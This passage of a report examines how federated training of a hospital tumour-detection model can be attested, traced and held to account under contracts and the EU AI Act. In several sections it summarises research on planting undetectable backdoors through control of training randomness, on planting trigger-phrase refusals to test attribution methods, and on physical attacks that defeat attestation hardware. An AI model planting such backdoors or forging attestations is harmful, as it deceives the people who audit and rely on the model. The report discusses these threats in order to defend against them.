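machine identity   5ac20e97
owner              cloud.example
valid              2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031
signed by          cloud.example
```

The verifier checks that the signature and dates are valid and that the machine identity matches the one in the token. If so, it passes the owner's name to the aggregator, which decides whether to accept that owner. The signer can be someone other than the owner, such as a company that sets up machines for the owner. The federation must decide in advance whose signatures to trust.

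Hospital B could truthfully sign an endorsement for its own server, but this would only confirm that B has physical access to the machine. An endorsement helps when it names an owner with no stake in the result, though it still doesn't show how well that owner secures the room where the machine is kept.

Endorsements can also go out of date. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, so a cloud company that sold a server after two years would leave behind an endorsement that stays valid for three more years. The draft provides no way to cancel a single endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend resetting the machine when it changes hands, which gives it a new identity that old endorsements don't match. The signer can also revoke the certificate behind its signature, but that cancels every endorsement that depends on the certificate.

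Chip makers can revoke a stolen attestation key. In November 2025 Intel confirmed that a program written by the researchers had produced fake tokens with a genuine key, and it updated its revocation lists. To reject the fake tokens, verifiers had to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. The researchers' sample checking tool came with an older copy, so it kept accepting them.

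Revocation worked here because the researchers reported what they had done. If B quietly took the key from its own server, Intel would have no reason to revoke it. If the federation later discovered the theft, it would have to doubt every token from that server since the earliest date B could have taken the key.

### What operators offer in late 2026

Google now publishes a registry of its host machines. As Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains, a verifier looks up the machine using the identifier in the certificate that comes with the token. The record gives the machine's location and the date Google last issued its attestation certificates. Google also puts a digest of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number into the token, so nobody can pass off one virtual machine's token as another's. The three hospitals could list these details in their signed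 configuration. They should also save the registry record with each token, because Google could later change or remove it.

Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure, has already added the registry check to its verification software. It would prefer Intel's endorsements, because any hosting company could issue them, but Google's check was ready to use. The first version of Intel's tool could extract machine identities but not yet produce signed endorsements, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum.

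On Amazon's cloud, the evidence of custody depends on how a customer rents the machine. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* explains that on a host reserved for one customer, the processor signs tokens with a key specific to the chip. On a shared host, it uses a key that AMD issues for Amazon, according to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*. The reserved host's signature can therefore be traced only to AMD, not to Amazon, so a hospital that rents a reserved host may get weaker evidence of who has custody of it.

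An alliance of blockchain projects, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular machines. This could work for a server in a hospital, but a witness sees the machine only on the day of the visit, and someone has to inspect every processor. The alliance has also planned automatic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared.

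The automatic checks would build on the design by Rezabek and colleagues. In that design, the protected virtual machine gets a second signed statement, from a security chip that the cloud company has certified. The verifier checks that both statements describe the same start-up of the machine. A prototype runs on Intel machines in Google's cloud.

The design treats the data centre as a neutral third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. This assumption is reasonable for the tumour model, since Google gains nothing if hospital B skips normalisation.

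### Who can open the machine

The value of a token therefore depends on where the training runs.

| Machine | Who has physical access | Who could vouch for custody | What a valid token shows about the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's own server | The hospital's staff and contractors | The hospital itself, or a witness on the day of a visit | It probably made no mistake in the measured software |
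| A server in a commercial cloud | The cloud company's staff | The cloud company | It very probably ran the measured software |
| A volunteer's computer | The volunteer | Usually nobody | Little, if the volunteer could profit from cheating |
| A phone | Its owner | Usually nobody, though the maker can confirm that the phone is genuine | Little about what the owner typed or changed |

Some federated systems put protected hardware at the participants' sites. Daly and colleagues mention that Intel designed OpenFL to run this way, so that the aggregator could check what code each site had run before using its update. Guo and colleagues, whose system signs a record for every training step, measured its speed on rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. The method was fast enough in their tests, but the simulated hospitals never had physical access to the machines.

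If the hospitals rent servers, hospital B can no longer tamper with its server, but its scans sit on a macher that the cloud company's staff can reach. Moving the server to hospital A would cause the same problem, because whoever takes custody from B may be able to read B's scans if the isolation fails. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that a government could also secretly compel a cloud company to provide access. For the three hospitals, this threatens the patients' privacy more than the training record, since a government is unlikely to care whether B normalised its scans.

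Cloud companies are making such arrangements easier. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google's service for joint computation on private data now supports NVIDIA GPUs and lets Intel check the tokens independently. The hospitals would no longer have to rely on Google to verify its own machines, but Google would still have custody of them.

Volunteers are harder to accommodate. Every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 findings either already required more than a valid token or began requiring more, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. One of them, Secret Network, lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically because Microsoft vouches for them with a signature. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. A federation that did the same would keep out most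 people who want to train on their own computers.

A token from a volunteer's computer can still help limit fake volunteers. Someone who took the key from one Intel server could invent a hundred volunteers, but all their tokens would contain the same machine identity, so the aggregator could limit each machine to one place in a round.

In Google's new keyboard system, training happens on attested servers, so phone owners can't interfere with it, although they can still upload false text. But users also need evidence about Google, which runs the servers. A registry entry confirming that a server belongs to Google wouldn't protect them from Google. They have to rely on the chip's isolation and on Google choosing not to attack its own machines. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security limitations.

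### How well the defenders' replies hold up

Guo and colleagues reply that provenance doesn't require the hardware to keep many secrets. The only secret in their design is the signing key, which is kept in a separate security processor, so the design is a good defence against software that spies on protected memory. But they assume that the cost and expertise involved will deter anyone from mounting an advanced physical attack on that processor.

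Later findings cast doubt on this assumption. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor under certain conditions. AMD considered the flaw outside the product's security guarantees but still released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025. A federation can require the corrected firmware. AMD planned no fix for the other physical attack, which could compromise a protected machine's integrity as well as its secrecy. A design that needs only integrity is therefore safer against remote attackers, but it can still fail against the machine's owner.

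Another defence is to have several independent operators run the same step and compare their results, so that one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, and all compromised operators would report the same false result. With *n* operators, a false result goes undetected with probability 0.1ⁿ. But each operator holds a copy of the data, so the chance that at least one could leak it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

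| Operators | Chance that a false result escapes notice | Chance that at least one operator could leak the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

This works well for secure aggregation, because each hospital can add up the masked updates itself and check the aggregator's total without seeing anyone else's unmasked update. It works poorly for local training, because B would have to send its scans to every operator. The operators would also all start from the data B gave them, so if B sent unnormalised scans and called them normalised, three honest operators would get the same faulty update.

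The figures also depend on the operators failing independently. Three servers with the same type of processor may share a flaw, and three companies may rent from the same data centre. The operators need either software that gives matching results or an agreed limit for rounding differences.

The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that a token still rules out ordinary mistakes. A technician who installs the wrong software by accident won't also forge a token to hide it. The aggregator can therefore use tokens from B's own server to catch outdated programs, wrong firmware and debugging tools left on, but only if the hardware measures them.

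Tokens also make lying more expensive. In an ordinary log, B can save €5,000 by skipping normalisation and entering an old digest, which takes no skill. To forge a token, B's staff would have to tamper with a hospital server and keep quiet about it. If this took €20,000 of a specialist's time, it would not be worth doing for one project. But B would pay only once, and the key would keep working until the chip maker revoked it. After four projects with the same saving, B would have recovered the €20,000, and later forgeries would cost almost nothing.

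## What an accurate record leaves unknown

Suppose hospital B has not tampered with its server, every digest in the tumour model's record matches, and every token is genuine. If an auditor replays the training and gets the same result, the auditor knows which programs turned which files into the model. But the outlines on the scans may not mark real tumours, the record may omit something that influenced the model, and the model may be unsafe for patients.

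### Whether the data is true

A file's hash does not show whether the diagnosis in it is correct. Suppose hospital C's export software mirrors each image but not the tumour outline that a radiologist drew on it, so all 600 outlines end up on the wrong side. C's digests are still accurate and its training replays exactly. C could even produce a valid zero-knowledge proof, because it did run the agreed program on the files it committed to.

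Invented records pass the same checks as real ones. If C added 600 artificial scans to its dataset before committing to it, C's share of each average would rise from 60% to 75%.

To find such errors, somebody has to compare the data with outside evidence, such as biopsy results or a second radiologist's opinion. A commitment helps because C can't swap bad scans for good ones before the inspection. Suppose 10% of C's outlines are wrong and a radiologist redraws 20 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong outline is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only 1% are wrong, it falls to 18%. Radiologists also disagree about where some tumours end, so a difference between two outlines isn't always an error.

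### Whether the record is complete

A record can be accurate about one training run and omit the others. Suppose the hospitals train the tumour model 20 times with different random seeds, and each version would find 80% of tumours in the long run. On a test with 100 tumours, each version's score would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would average about 87%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because versions tested on the same scans make similar mistakes. But if the hospitals published only the winning run, doctors would still expect too much of the model, even though its record and score could both be genuine.

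The hospitals could prevent this by logging each run before it starts. A federation has an advantage over a single company because a full run involves all three hospitals, so each would have its own entries for the 19 discarded versions. But when one hospital runs trials alone, such as testing five ways to clean its data, the others have no record of them.

The data used to train the starting model can also influence the final model. The digest 9b41c7e2 identifies the starting model's file, but not the data its publisher trained it on. That data might include patients whose scans the hospitals later use for testing, which would inflate the scores, or patients who never consented. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Publishers can leave the parent field blank, and nobody verifies what they enter.

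A model can even influence another without passing on any weights, through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. If Hospital A had a commercial program draw its tumour outlines and its radiologists only approved them, the shared model would learn the program's tendencies, including its mistakes. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution*, a set of definitions for deciding when two models are related, counts distillation as descent. A's record would contain a digest of the outlines but might not mention the program. Reading A's training code can reveal an undeclared software dependency, but it wouldn't reveal that a program drew the outlines.

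### Whether the model is safe and fair

A model trained on accurate data, with a complete record, can still harm patients. Suppose a test includes 950 tumours in adults and 50 in children, and the model finds 95% of the adults' tumours and 60% of the children's. Its overall score is 93%, so the hospitals would notice the problem only if they scored children separately. The record could help them decide where to look, for example if it shows that most of the scans came from clinics for adults, but they would still need to test how well the model works on children.

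Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, makes a similar distinction for software written by AI agents, proposing to decide in advance what each kind of evidence may establish. A list of components, for instance, can show what a product contains but not that it meets its requirements, and signed provenance should not automatically count as proof of safety.

Testing can't rule out an undetectable backdoor, which is one reason to collect evidence during training, but process records can miss one too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, a trainer can plant such a backdoor while running the agreed program on the agreed data, by controlling the program's random choices. A record of the program and the data would look normal. As one defence, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest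 that several parties generate the random numbers together. The hospitals could each commit to a secret number, reveal the numbers once all three had committed, and use the sum as the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise. If the hospitals hire a company to design the training program, a perfect record shows only that they ran the program the company gave them.

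### Why a list of contributors doesn't identify causes

When a model goes wrong, the record shows who took part and how much weight each participant had, but the blame doesn't necessarily divide in the same proportions. Suppose the three hospitals also train a language model on doctors' notes, with 6,000 notes at A, 3,000 at B and 1,000 at C. B's weight in each average is 3,000/10,000, or 0.3.

For example, one number in the model may already have its correct value of 0.50. In one round, A and C return 0.50, but B has a batch of corrupted notes and returns 0.90. The average is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62. B causes the entire 0.12 change, although it has 30% of the weight.

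B then repairs its notes. In the next round, all three hospitals start from 0.62, and local training moves each one halfway back toward 0.50, so the new average is 0.56. The table compares this with the outcome if the aggregator had left B out of the faulty round.

| | Before the faulty round | After it | One round later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With B's faulty update | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Without B in that round | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

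Suppose the aggregator discovers the fault at this point and subtracts B's contribution of 0.12 from the current model. The result is 0.44 instead of 0.50, because the hospitals were correcting B's error in the second round and their corrections are still in the model. In a real model, one wrong value also changes how training adjusts the others, so the aggregator can't work out a simple correction. It has to restore the model from before the faulty round and repeat every round since.

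Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, define the usual, stricter standard for completely removing a participant as retraining from scratch without that participant. They also argue that updates during certain critical periods of training have unusually large and lasting effects. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes how language models remember recent training examples more strongly than earlier ones. A participant's round number and weight are therefore not reliable measures of its influence.

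Nguyen and Pham try to approximate full retraining with fewer resources. During training, the aggregator keeps a summary of the direction of each participant's updates. When a participant must be removed, the aggregator continues training with only the participants whose updates helped the shared model and least resembled the departing participant's. In tests on small images, this took about 69% less communication and 57% to 61% less computation than retraining. The aggregator needs the individual updates to make the summaries, so a log of digests isn't enough.

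The named contributor may not have done the training. *When FL Clients Cannot Train* (Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 29 systems in which a sensor or other small device hands some or all of its training to a more powerful machine. The update still counts as the device owner's. If B hired a cloud company to do this training, an entry signed by B might not show whose mistake corrupted the update.

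### Estimating who caused a behaviour

Some researchers try to infer causes from the models themselves. Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, use the fact that federated averaging is a weighted sum. Inside one layer of the language model, before any non-linear step, the output for a given input is

shared output = 0.6 × A's output + 0.3 × B's output + 0.1 × C's output,

where each hospital's output is what the layer would produce with that hospital's weights. If the three outputs are 1, 6 and 1, the shared output is 2.5, of which B accounts for 1.8.

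Their method runs each participant's version of selected late layers as the shared model writes an answer. It gives more credit for values that strongly affect the next word, and adds up the credit over the whole answer. To test it on answers with a known source, they trained two of six participants to give a fixed refusal whenever a nonsense phrase appeared in a question, then checked whether the method identified one of those two.

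In the main test, across four small language models and four subjects, the method was right 98.6% of the time on average, while guessing would have been right about a third of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% and improved after the first one or two rounds. In a second test with 55 participants, 25 of whom had the planted refusal, it was right 92% of the time for one model and 95% for another, compared with 45% for guessing. These results are impressive, but each set-up in the main test used only five questions, and a planted refusal is much more distinctive than an ordinary mistake. An ordinary answer may also come from the starting model's earlier training.

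The method also needs every participant's unmasked model, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. In round 50, A's model already contains whatever B contributed in the first 49 rounds, because A started from the shared model, so the method may credit A with something that came from B.

For models that sort images or texts into categories, *TraceFL* (2023) reports 99% accuracy in finding the participant responsible for a prediction.

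*FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a participant trained on documents that its licence didn't allow it to use. The publisher first marks the documents, for instance by adding facts about invented people. A model that can reproduce these facts was probably trained on the documents, but nobody can tell from the shared model which participant used them.

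FedAttr works with secure aggregation by comparing totals. The aggregator requests one sum of updates from a group that includes B and another from a slightly smaller group that doesn't. It repeats this with other random groups, and the average difference gives an estimate of B's update. The publisher then measures how much this estimate strengthens the mark in the current shared model and combines the results over several rounds.

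In the main test, three of ten participants used marked documents. After five rounds, FedAttr had identified all three and flagged nobody else. A simpler test, which looked for the mark in each participant's actual update, wrongly flagged an average of at least four of the other seven. All the participants had started from a shared model that had learned the mark in earlier rounds. When the participants' data differed strongly, FedAttr identified only 67% of those who had used marked documents. In the most extreme case, it wrongly flagged 11% of those who had not.

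Zhang, Guo and Huang assume that everyone follows the protocol, and their method needs enough participants to form large groups. With three hospitals, the smaller group would contain only one, so the aggregator would see that hospital's update unmasked.

Neither planted refusals nor marked documents resemble hospital B's missing normalisation, so these error rates don't show how well such methods would have traced it. Even a correct result would only identify B as the source, and the hospitals would still have to find out what went wrong there.

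### Inferring a model's ancestry

Other tests look for evidence of a model's ancestors in the finished model, so they don't rely on anyone's record. They mostly work because fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model resembles its parent. Sharing an architecture doesn't make two models related under Cisco's definitions. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Llama 2 but counts as unrelated because its makers trained it from scratch. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats two models as unrelated, since a false accusation can do immediate harm.

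The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir samples a model's weights at fixed positions and compares them with samples from 37 well-known base models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it needs 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. In one comparison, a compressed copy of a Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, the tool chose the correct parent every time. It also made no false matches in 107 pairs of unrelated models, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 3%.

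Such a tool flags a conflict when a company declares one base model but the weights strongly match another. The company may not have lied. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the stated ancestry can also be wrong because of an incorrect entry or a copy uploaded by somebody else.

A similarity score is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days before seeing it beside the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore always shows such background scores and labels a match "statistical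 consistency, not proof".

When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't read its weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares answers instead. It selects multiple-choice questions that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do, and checks whether the online model makes the same mistakes. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer as its parent 39 times, and an unrelated model did so 10 times.

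Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of related pairs when its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated pairs to match. At those rates, if an auditor checked 1,000 models and ten were descendants, the method would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others. The test assumes that the company doesn't detect the questions and change the model's answers.

Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first. Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction from the probability that each model gives to particular training examples. Fine-tuning raises this probability, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. If one model shows traces of mathematics training and another shows traces of both mathematics and translation, the first is more likely to be the parent. On 25 family trees of language models, their main method identified the correct parent 74% of the time with the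 original training examples, and 56% with only similar ones. Guessing would have been right 13% to 17% of the time. The method can't handle models made by merging several parents.

Evidence for image models is weaker. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image generators and found only a moderate correlation, 0.46, between how different two models appeared and how far apart they were in the documented family tree. Many methods also choose the most similar candidate, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). If the real parent isn't among the candidates, such a method will name the wrong model.

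Even a correct match identifies only an ancestor. Many different datasets, settings and numbers of training rounds could lead from the same parent to similar weights, so the match can't show which the trainer used or whether patients had consented. The tool by Bin Adil and Aamir sometimes can't tell whether a model descends from version 0.1 or version 0.3 of the same Mistral model, and two neighbouring checkpoints of the tumour model would probably be even more alike. A test might therefore show that a company's product came from the hospitals' model, but not whether the company started from round 11 or round 12, when hospital B's fault began. Distillation leaves no inherited weights, so no test based on weights would detect that a company had trained a new model on the tumour model's outputs.

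## Who answers for a false or missing record

Suppose investigators trace the tumour model's fault to round 12 and find hospital B's signature on the false entry. The signature shows that someone used B's private key. To demand an explanation or compensation, the other hospitals also need to know which organisation the key belongs to, what that organisation promised, and who can enforce the promise.

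### From a key to an organisation

Institutions usually link keys to organisations through certificates. GovTech Singapore advises federations to issue one certificate per participant machine and to record each certificate's owner, expiry date and revocation status. If B leaves the federation and its key signs an entry two months later, these records show that the entry came from a former member.

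The certificate names the hospital, but not the technician who changed the settings or the manager who should have noticed. Servers normally sign automatically, so a signature may not reflect anyone's decision. GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* therefore recommends that federations identify the decisions that need formal sign-off, such as admitting a participant, choosing privacy controls and releasing the model. B's head of imaging could also sign the preparation procedure once, and the server could then sign each use of it.

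A contract sets out what B owes the others. GovTech Singapore's suggested topics for a federation agreement include data quality, access to logs, incidents and what happens when a member leaves, but not liability. A toolkit from the university group UHasselt Biomedical Data Sciences recommends defining each partner's liabilities. Without such a term, the hospitals would have to argue afterwards about how much of the damage B should pay for.

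Anonymous volunteers can at least lose a deposit, as in AuditFL. But a volunteer who deposits €50 can lose no more than that, even after ruining a €20,000 training run. If the fault comes to light a year later, after the volunteer has withdrawn the deposit, nobody can recover anything. Deposits therefore work best for faults that software can detect within the round, such as a missing update.

Phone owners are the hardest to hold responsible, and there is little reason to try. The aggregator often has no identifier for an individual phone, and the phone's owner didn't choose the training settings or prepare the data. The company that runs the training and releases the model is the natural one to hold responsible for the result, so evidence about its servers is more useful than evidence about each phone.

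### When the EU's AI Act applies

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes duties by law. Most of the Act's record-keeping duties concern "high-risk" systems. *PoCoFL* explains that these include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and the tumour model would probably count as high-risk.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed these duties through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No authority can yet have fined anyone for breaching them.

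A system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt from the AI Act's duties unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where product-safety law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, which could reduce the duties for medical devices.

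The Act also exempts research and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It therefore wouldn't require the hospitals to record round 12 while training the tumour model. If they later turned the model into a product, they would have to document how they developed it, but they couldn't recreate any records they hadn't kept.

### Who counts as the provider

Most of the duties fall on the provider. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. The definition also covers those who give the system away or put it into service for their own use.

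The definition doesn't mention models that several parties develop together. The Commission's guidelines cover this case for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The provider is usually either the consortium's coordinator or the whole consortium, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, although the contracts and other circumstances can change this. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, and the tumour model isn't a general-purpose model. The table therefore relies mainly on the Act's definition and its rules on later changes.

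| What happens to the tumour model | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| The hospitals form a joint company, which releases the model under its name | The joint company |
| Hospital A coordinates the training and releases the model under its name | Hospital A |
| Each hospital puts its own copy into service under its own name | Each hospital, for its own copy |
| A manufacturer puts its trademark on the released model | The manufacturer |
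| Hospital C retrains the released model for children, which the original assessment didn't cover | Hospital C, for the new version |

In the last two cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. If A knew about the fault in round 12, it would have to tell the manufacturer. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

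If A is the provider, hospital B may still have duties as a supplier. A provider and anyone who supplies it with a model, component, service or process must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The 2026 amendment introduced fines for breaking this rule. The Act doesn't specify whether a model update counts as a component, so B could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The hospitals should sign an agreement anyway, because A can't describe B's data preparation without B's help.

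Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so A wouldn't need an agreement with the makers of an open-source training framework. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even open-source ones.

### Which duties a provenance record helps to meet

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain. Several of the required descriptions overlap with a provenance record.

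| What the provider must document | Items that help | What the provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| The system's version and how it relates to earlier ones | Version identifiers, checkpoint digests | An explanation of the changes |
| Pre-trained models and outside tools | Starting-model digest, container image digest | How the provider used or modified them |
| The origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Dataset handles, preprocessing digests | A readable description of the data and the methods |
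| Training methods | Signed configuration, code commit | The reasons for the main design choices |
| Testing | Digests of the tested model and the test data | The results, in reports that the responsible people have dated and signed |
| Accuracy for particular groups of people | None | Separate tests for those groups |
| Risk management and human oversight | None | The whole assessment |

A digest can't replace any of these descriptions. An official who reads "3be87f10" learns nothing about how the hospitals normalised their scans, though the digest can help show which files a written description refers to. The annex doesn't ask for digests or attestation tokens, and the signatures it asks for on test reports have to come from the people responsible.

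The Act also requires providers to have procedures for managing data, an internal plan assigning responsibilities to managers and staff, and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data and models. Attested training or proofs about updates could form part of those measures. But *PoCoFL*, which maps several of these duties to technical evidence, warns that a proof alone doesn't make a deployment lawful. For example, a hospital can prove a property of the scans it committed to, but the Act also calls for data that suits the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

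The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they function. For the tumour model, such a log might show which version outlined a patient's scan on Tuesday morning. *PoCoFL* maps this duty to evidence from training rounds, but notes that the mapping isn't a legal assessment. Article 12's wording fits the model's use better than its training, so a complete training transcript probably wouldn't meet the duty.

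Even detailed operating logs may miss the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than from a single output. If a radiologist approved every outline without looking at it, both the training record and the system's log could look normal.

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document the models' training, testing and evaluation and give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A coordinator that has seen only commitments can't write that summary, so it should get a description of the data from each participant before training begins.

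### Official advice and draft standards

Other official documents give more practical advice but don't bind anyone by themselves. The UK's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice calls for audit trails of models and datasets, according to *PoCoFL*. MLex's *Singapore launches new privacy-enhancing technology guides, expands PET Sandbox* (2026) reports that Singapore's data protection commission and media development authority released a guide to federated learning on 20 July 2026. GovTech Singapore's deployment guide accompanies it.

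GovTech Singapore recommends an evidence pack for any federated model that goes into production. It contains lists of the approved participants and the data, the training configuration, the privacy settings, the test results, and plans for incidents and rollback. This is much closer to what the three hospitals need than the AI Act's general wording, but there is no legal penalty for ignoring it. The hospitals can make the pack binding by requiring it in their contract.

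They would still have to choose a format for the record. Where no harmonised standard (one written to support EU law) exists, the AI Act lets a provider describe its own solutions in detail, so the lack of a common format doesn't excuse missing documentation.

One proposal is a draft on AI model lifecycle attestation submitted to the IETF. Liu and Tsai describe it as an individual Internet-Draft, meaning its authors submitted it themselves and the IETF has not endorsed it. The proposed record contains digests of a model's original weights, its compressed version and the program that compressed it, along with an error tolerance for each layer. Liu and Tsai warn that someone could hide a targeted edit within such tolerances. A contract can refer to the draft, but it should name the exact version because the text may change.

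### Whether liability deters a false entry

Supporters of signed records argue that B won't sign a false statement because B would be held responsible for it. In the earlier example, that risk deters B only if the chance of losing the €200,000 is above 2.5%.

B loses the money only if someone discovers the false entry, proves that it came from B and enforces a claim. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5%, and half of proven claims succeed. The table shows how signatures and inspections might change the result.

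| Arrangement | Discovery | Proof that B made the entry | Successful claim | Chance that B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned log | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Signed log | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Signed log and regular inspections | 20% | 90% | 50% | 9% |

These percentages are invented to illustrate what a signature can change. The signature makes B's responsibility much easier to prove, but B still gains by lying until inspections make discovery more likely. With inspections, B loses an average of €18,000 by lying, well above the €5,000 it saves.

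The AI Act might not provide those inspections. On a reasoned request, an authority can demand the documents that show a system's conformity and any operating logs the provider controls. If A is the provider, the authority receives a record in which B's entries look correct. An importer must keep a system off the EU market if it has sufficient reason to think the documentation is falsified, but it would see the same consistent record. A provider must also investigate when it learns that its system presents a risk, but by then the model may have missed tumours.

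For the systems that the AI Office supervises, its officials may enter business premises, copy data, question staff and order an operator to keep evidence. National authorities supervise other systems and have their own inspection powers. But the Act's definition of "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and organisations that use AI systems. It doesn't mention a hospital that only contributed to the training. B would count as an operator if it used the finished model. Otherwise, the other hospitals may need a contractual right to inspect its scans.

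Baracaldo and colleagues want a third party to be able to settle participants' conflicting claims. An independent auditor could do this without giving hospitals A and C access to B's patient data. The contract would have to specify who appoints the auditor, who pays, and whether the hospitals must accept the findings.

### How long records and keys must last

The provider of a high-risk system must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after release and its operating logs for at least six months. If B signs its entry for round 12 in May 2028 and the model reaches the market in March 2029, the documentation must remain available until March 2039, almost eleven years after B signed.

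B's certificate will probably have expired by then. To check the old signature, an auditor needs:

- B's public key and certificate
- a reliable timestamp showing that B signed while the certificate was valid
- the revocation records, in case someone had reported the key stolen.

To check an attestation token, the auditor also needs the chip maker's certificates and the reference values from that time. Nobody needs B's old private key to check a signature, so B should delete that key once it stops signing with it. If researchers start to find weaknesses in the hash function, the federation should hash the files again with a newer one and timestamp the results before anyone can forge a match.

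The ten-year rule covers documentation, but its list doesn't include training scans or individual updates, and the rule applies to the provider rather than to every participant. B could therefore delete its prepared scans in 2030. An auditor in 2035 could still confirm that B had signed the digest 3be87f10, but could no longer examine the scans.

Keeping the updates requires little storage. If the tumour model has 25 million weights of four bytes each, an update takes up 100 megabytes, and all 150 updates from the three hospitals take up 15 gigabytes. The scans need more space, and data-protection law may require B to delete some of them. GovTech Singapore advises federations to agree in advance on which intermediate files they will delete.

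Organisations may also close within ten years. EU countries must set rules for keeping a bankrupt provider's documents available, but this duty doesn't cover the other participants' documents. The hospitals could store encrypted copies of their evidence in an independent archive and appoint a second key holder who can release the copies to an auditor.

### What follows when a record is missing

Liability for false records can encourage participants to keep fewer records. If a false entry could cost B €200,000 and a missing one costs nothing, B's safest choice is to leave the entry blank.

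The AI Act puts most of this risk on the provider, which must demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. If A has lost essential documentation, it may be unable to demonstrate conformity even if the model works well. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. B might face no penalty under the Act for the gap that caused the problem.

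The AI Office can escalate when an operator of a system it supervises doesn't answer a request for information. The operator doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer must be correct. If the Office then issues a formal decision, the operator must answer, and the Office can fine it for incomplete information. The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the operator's average daily income or turnover until the operator complies.

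The hospitals need their own rule for gaps in the training record. An invented contract clause might look like this:

```
TRAINING RECORDS
1. The aggregator excludes any update that lacks a complete, signed record.
2. Each hospital keeps its scans, settings files and updates for the agreed
   period, unless the law requires earlier deletion.
3. The independent auditor may inspect these files on 14 days' notice.
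4. A hospital that reports its own error within 10 days of finding it pays
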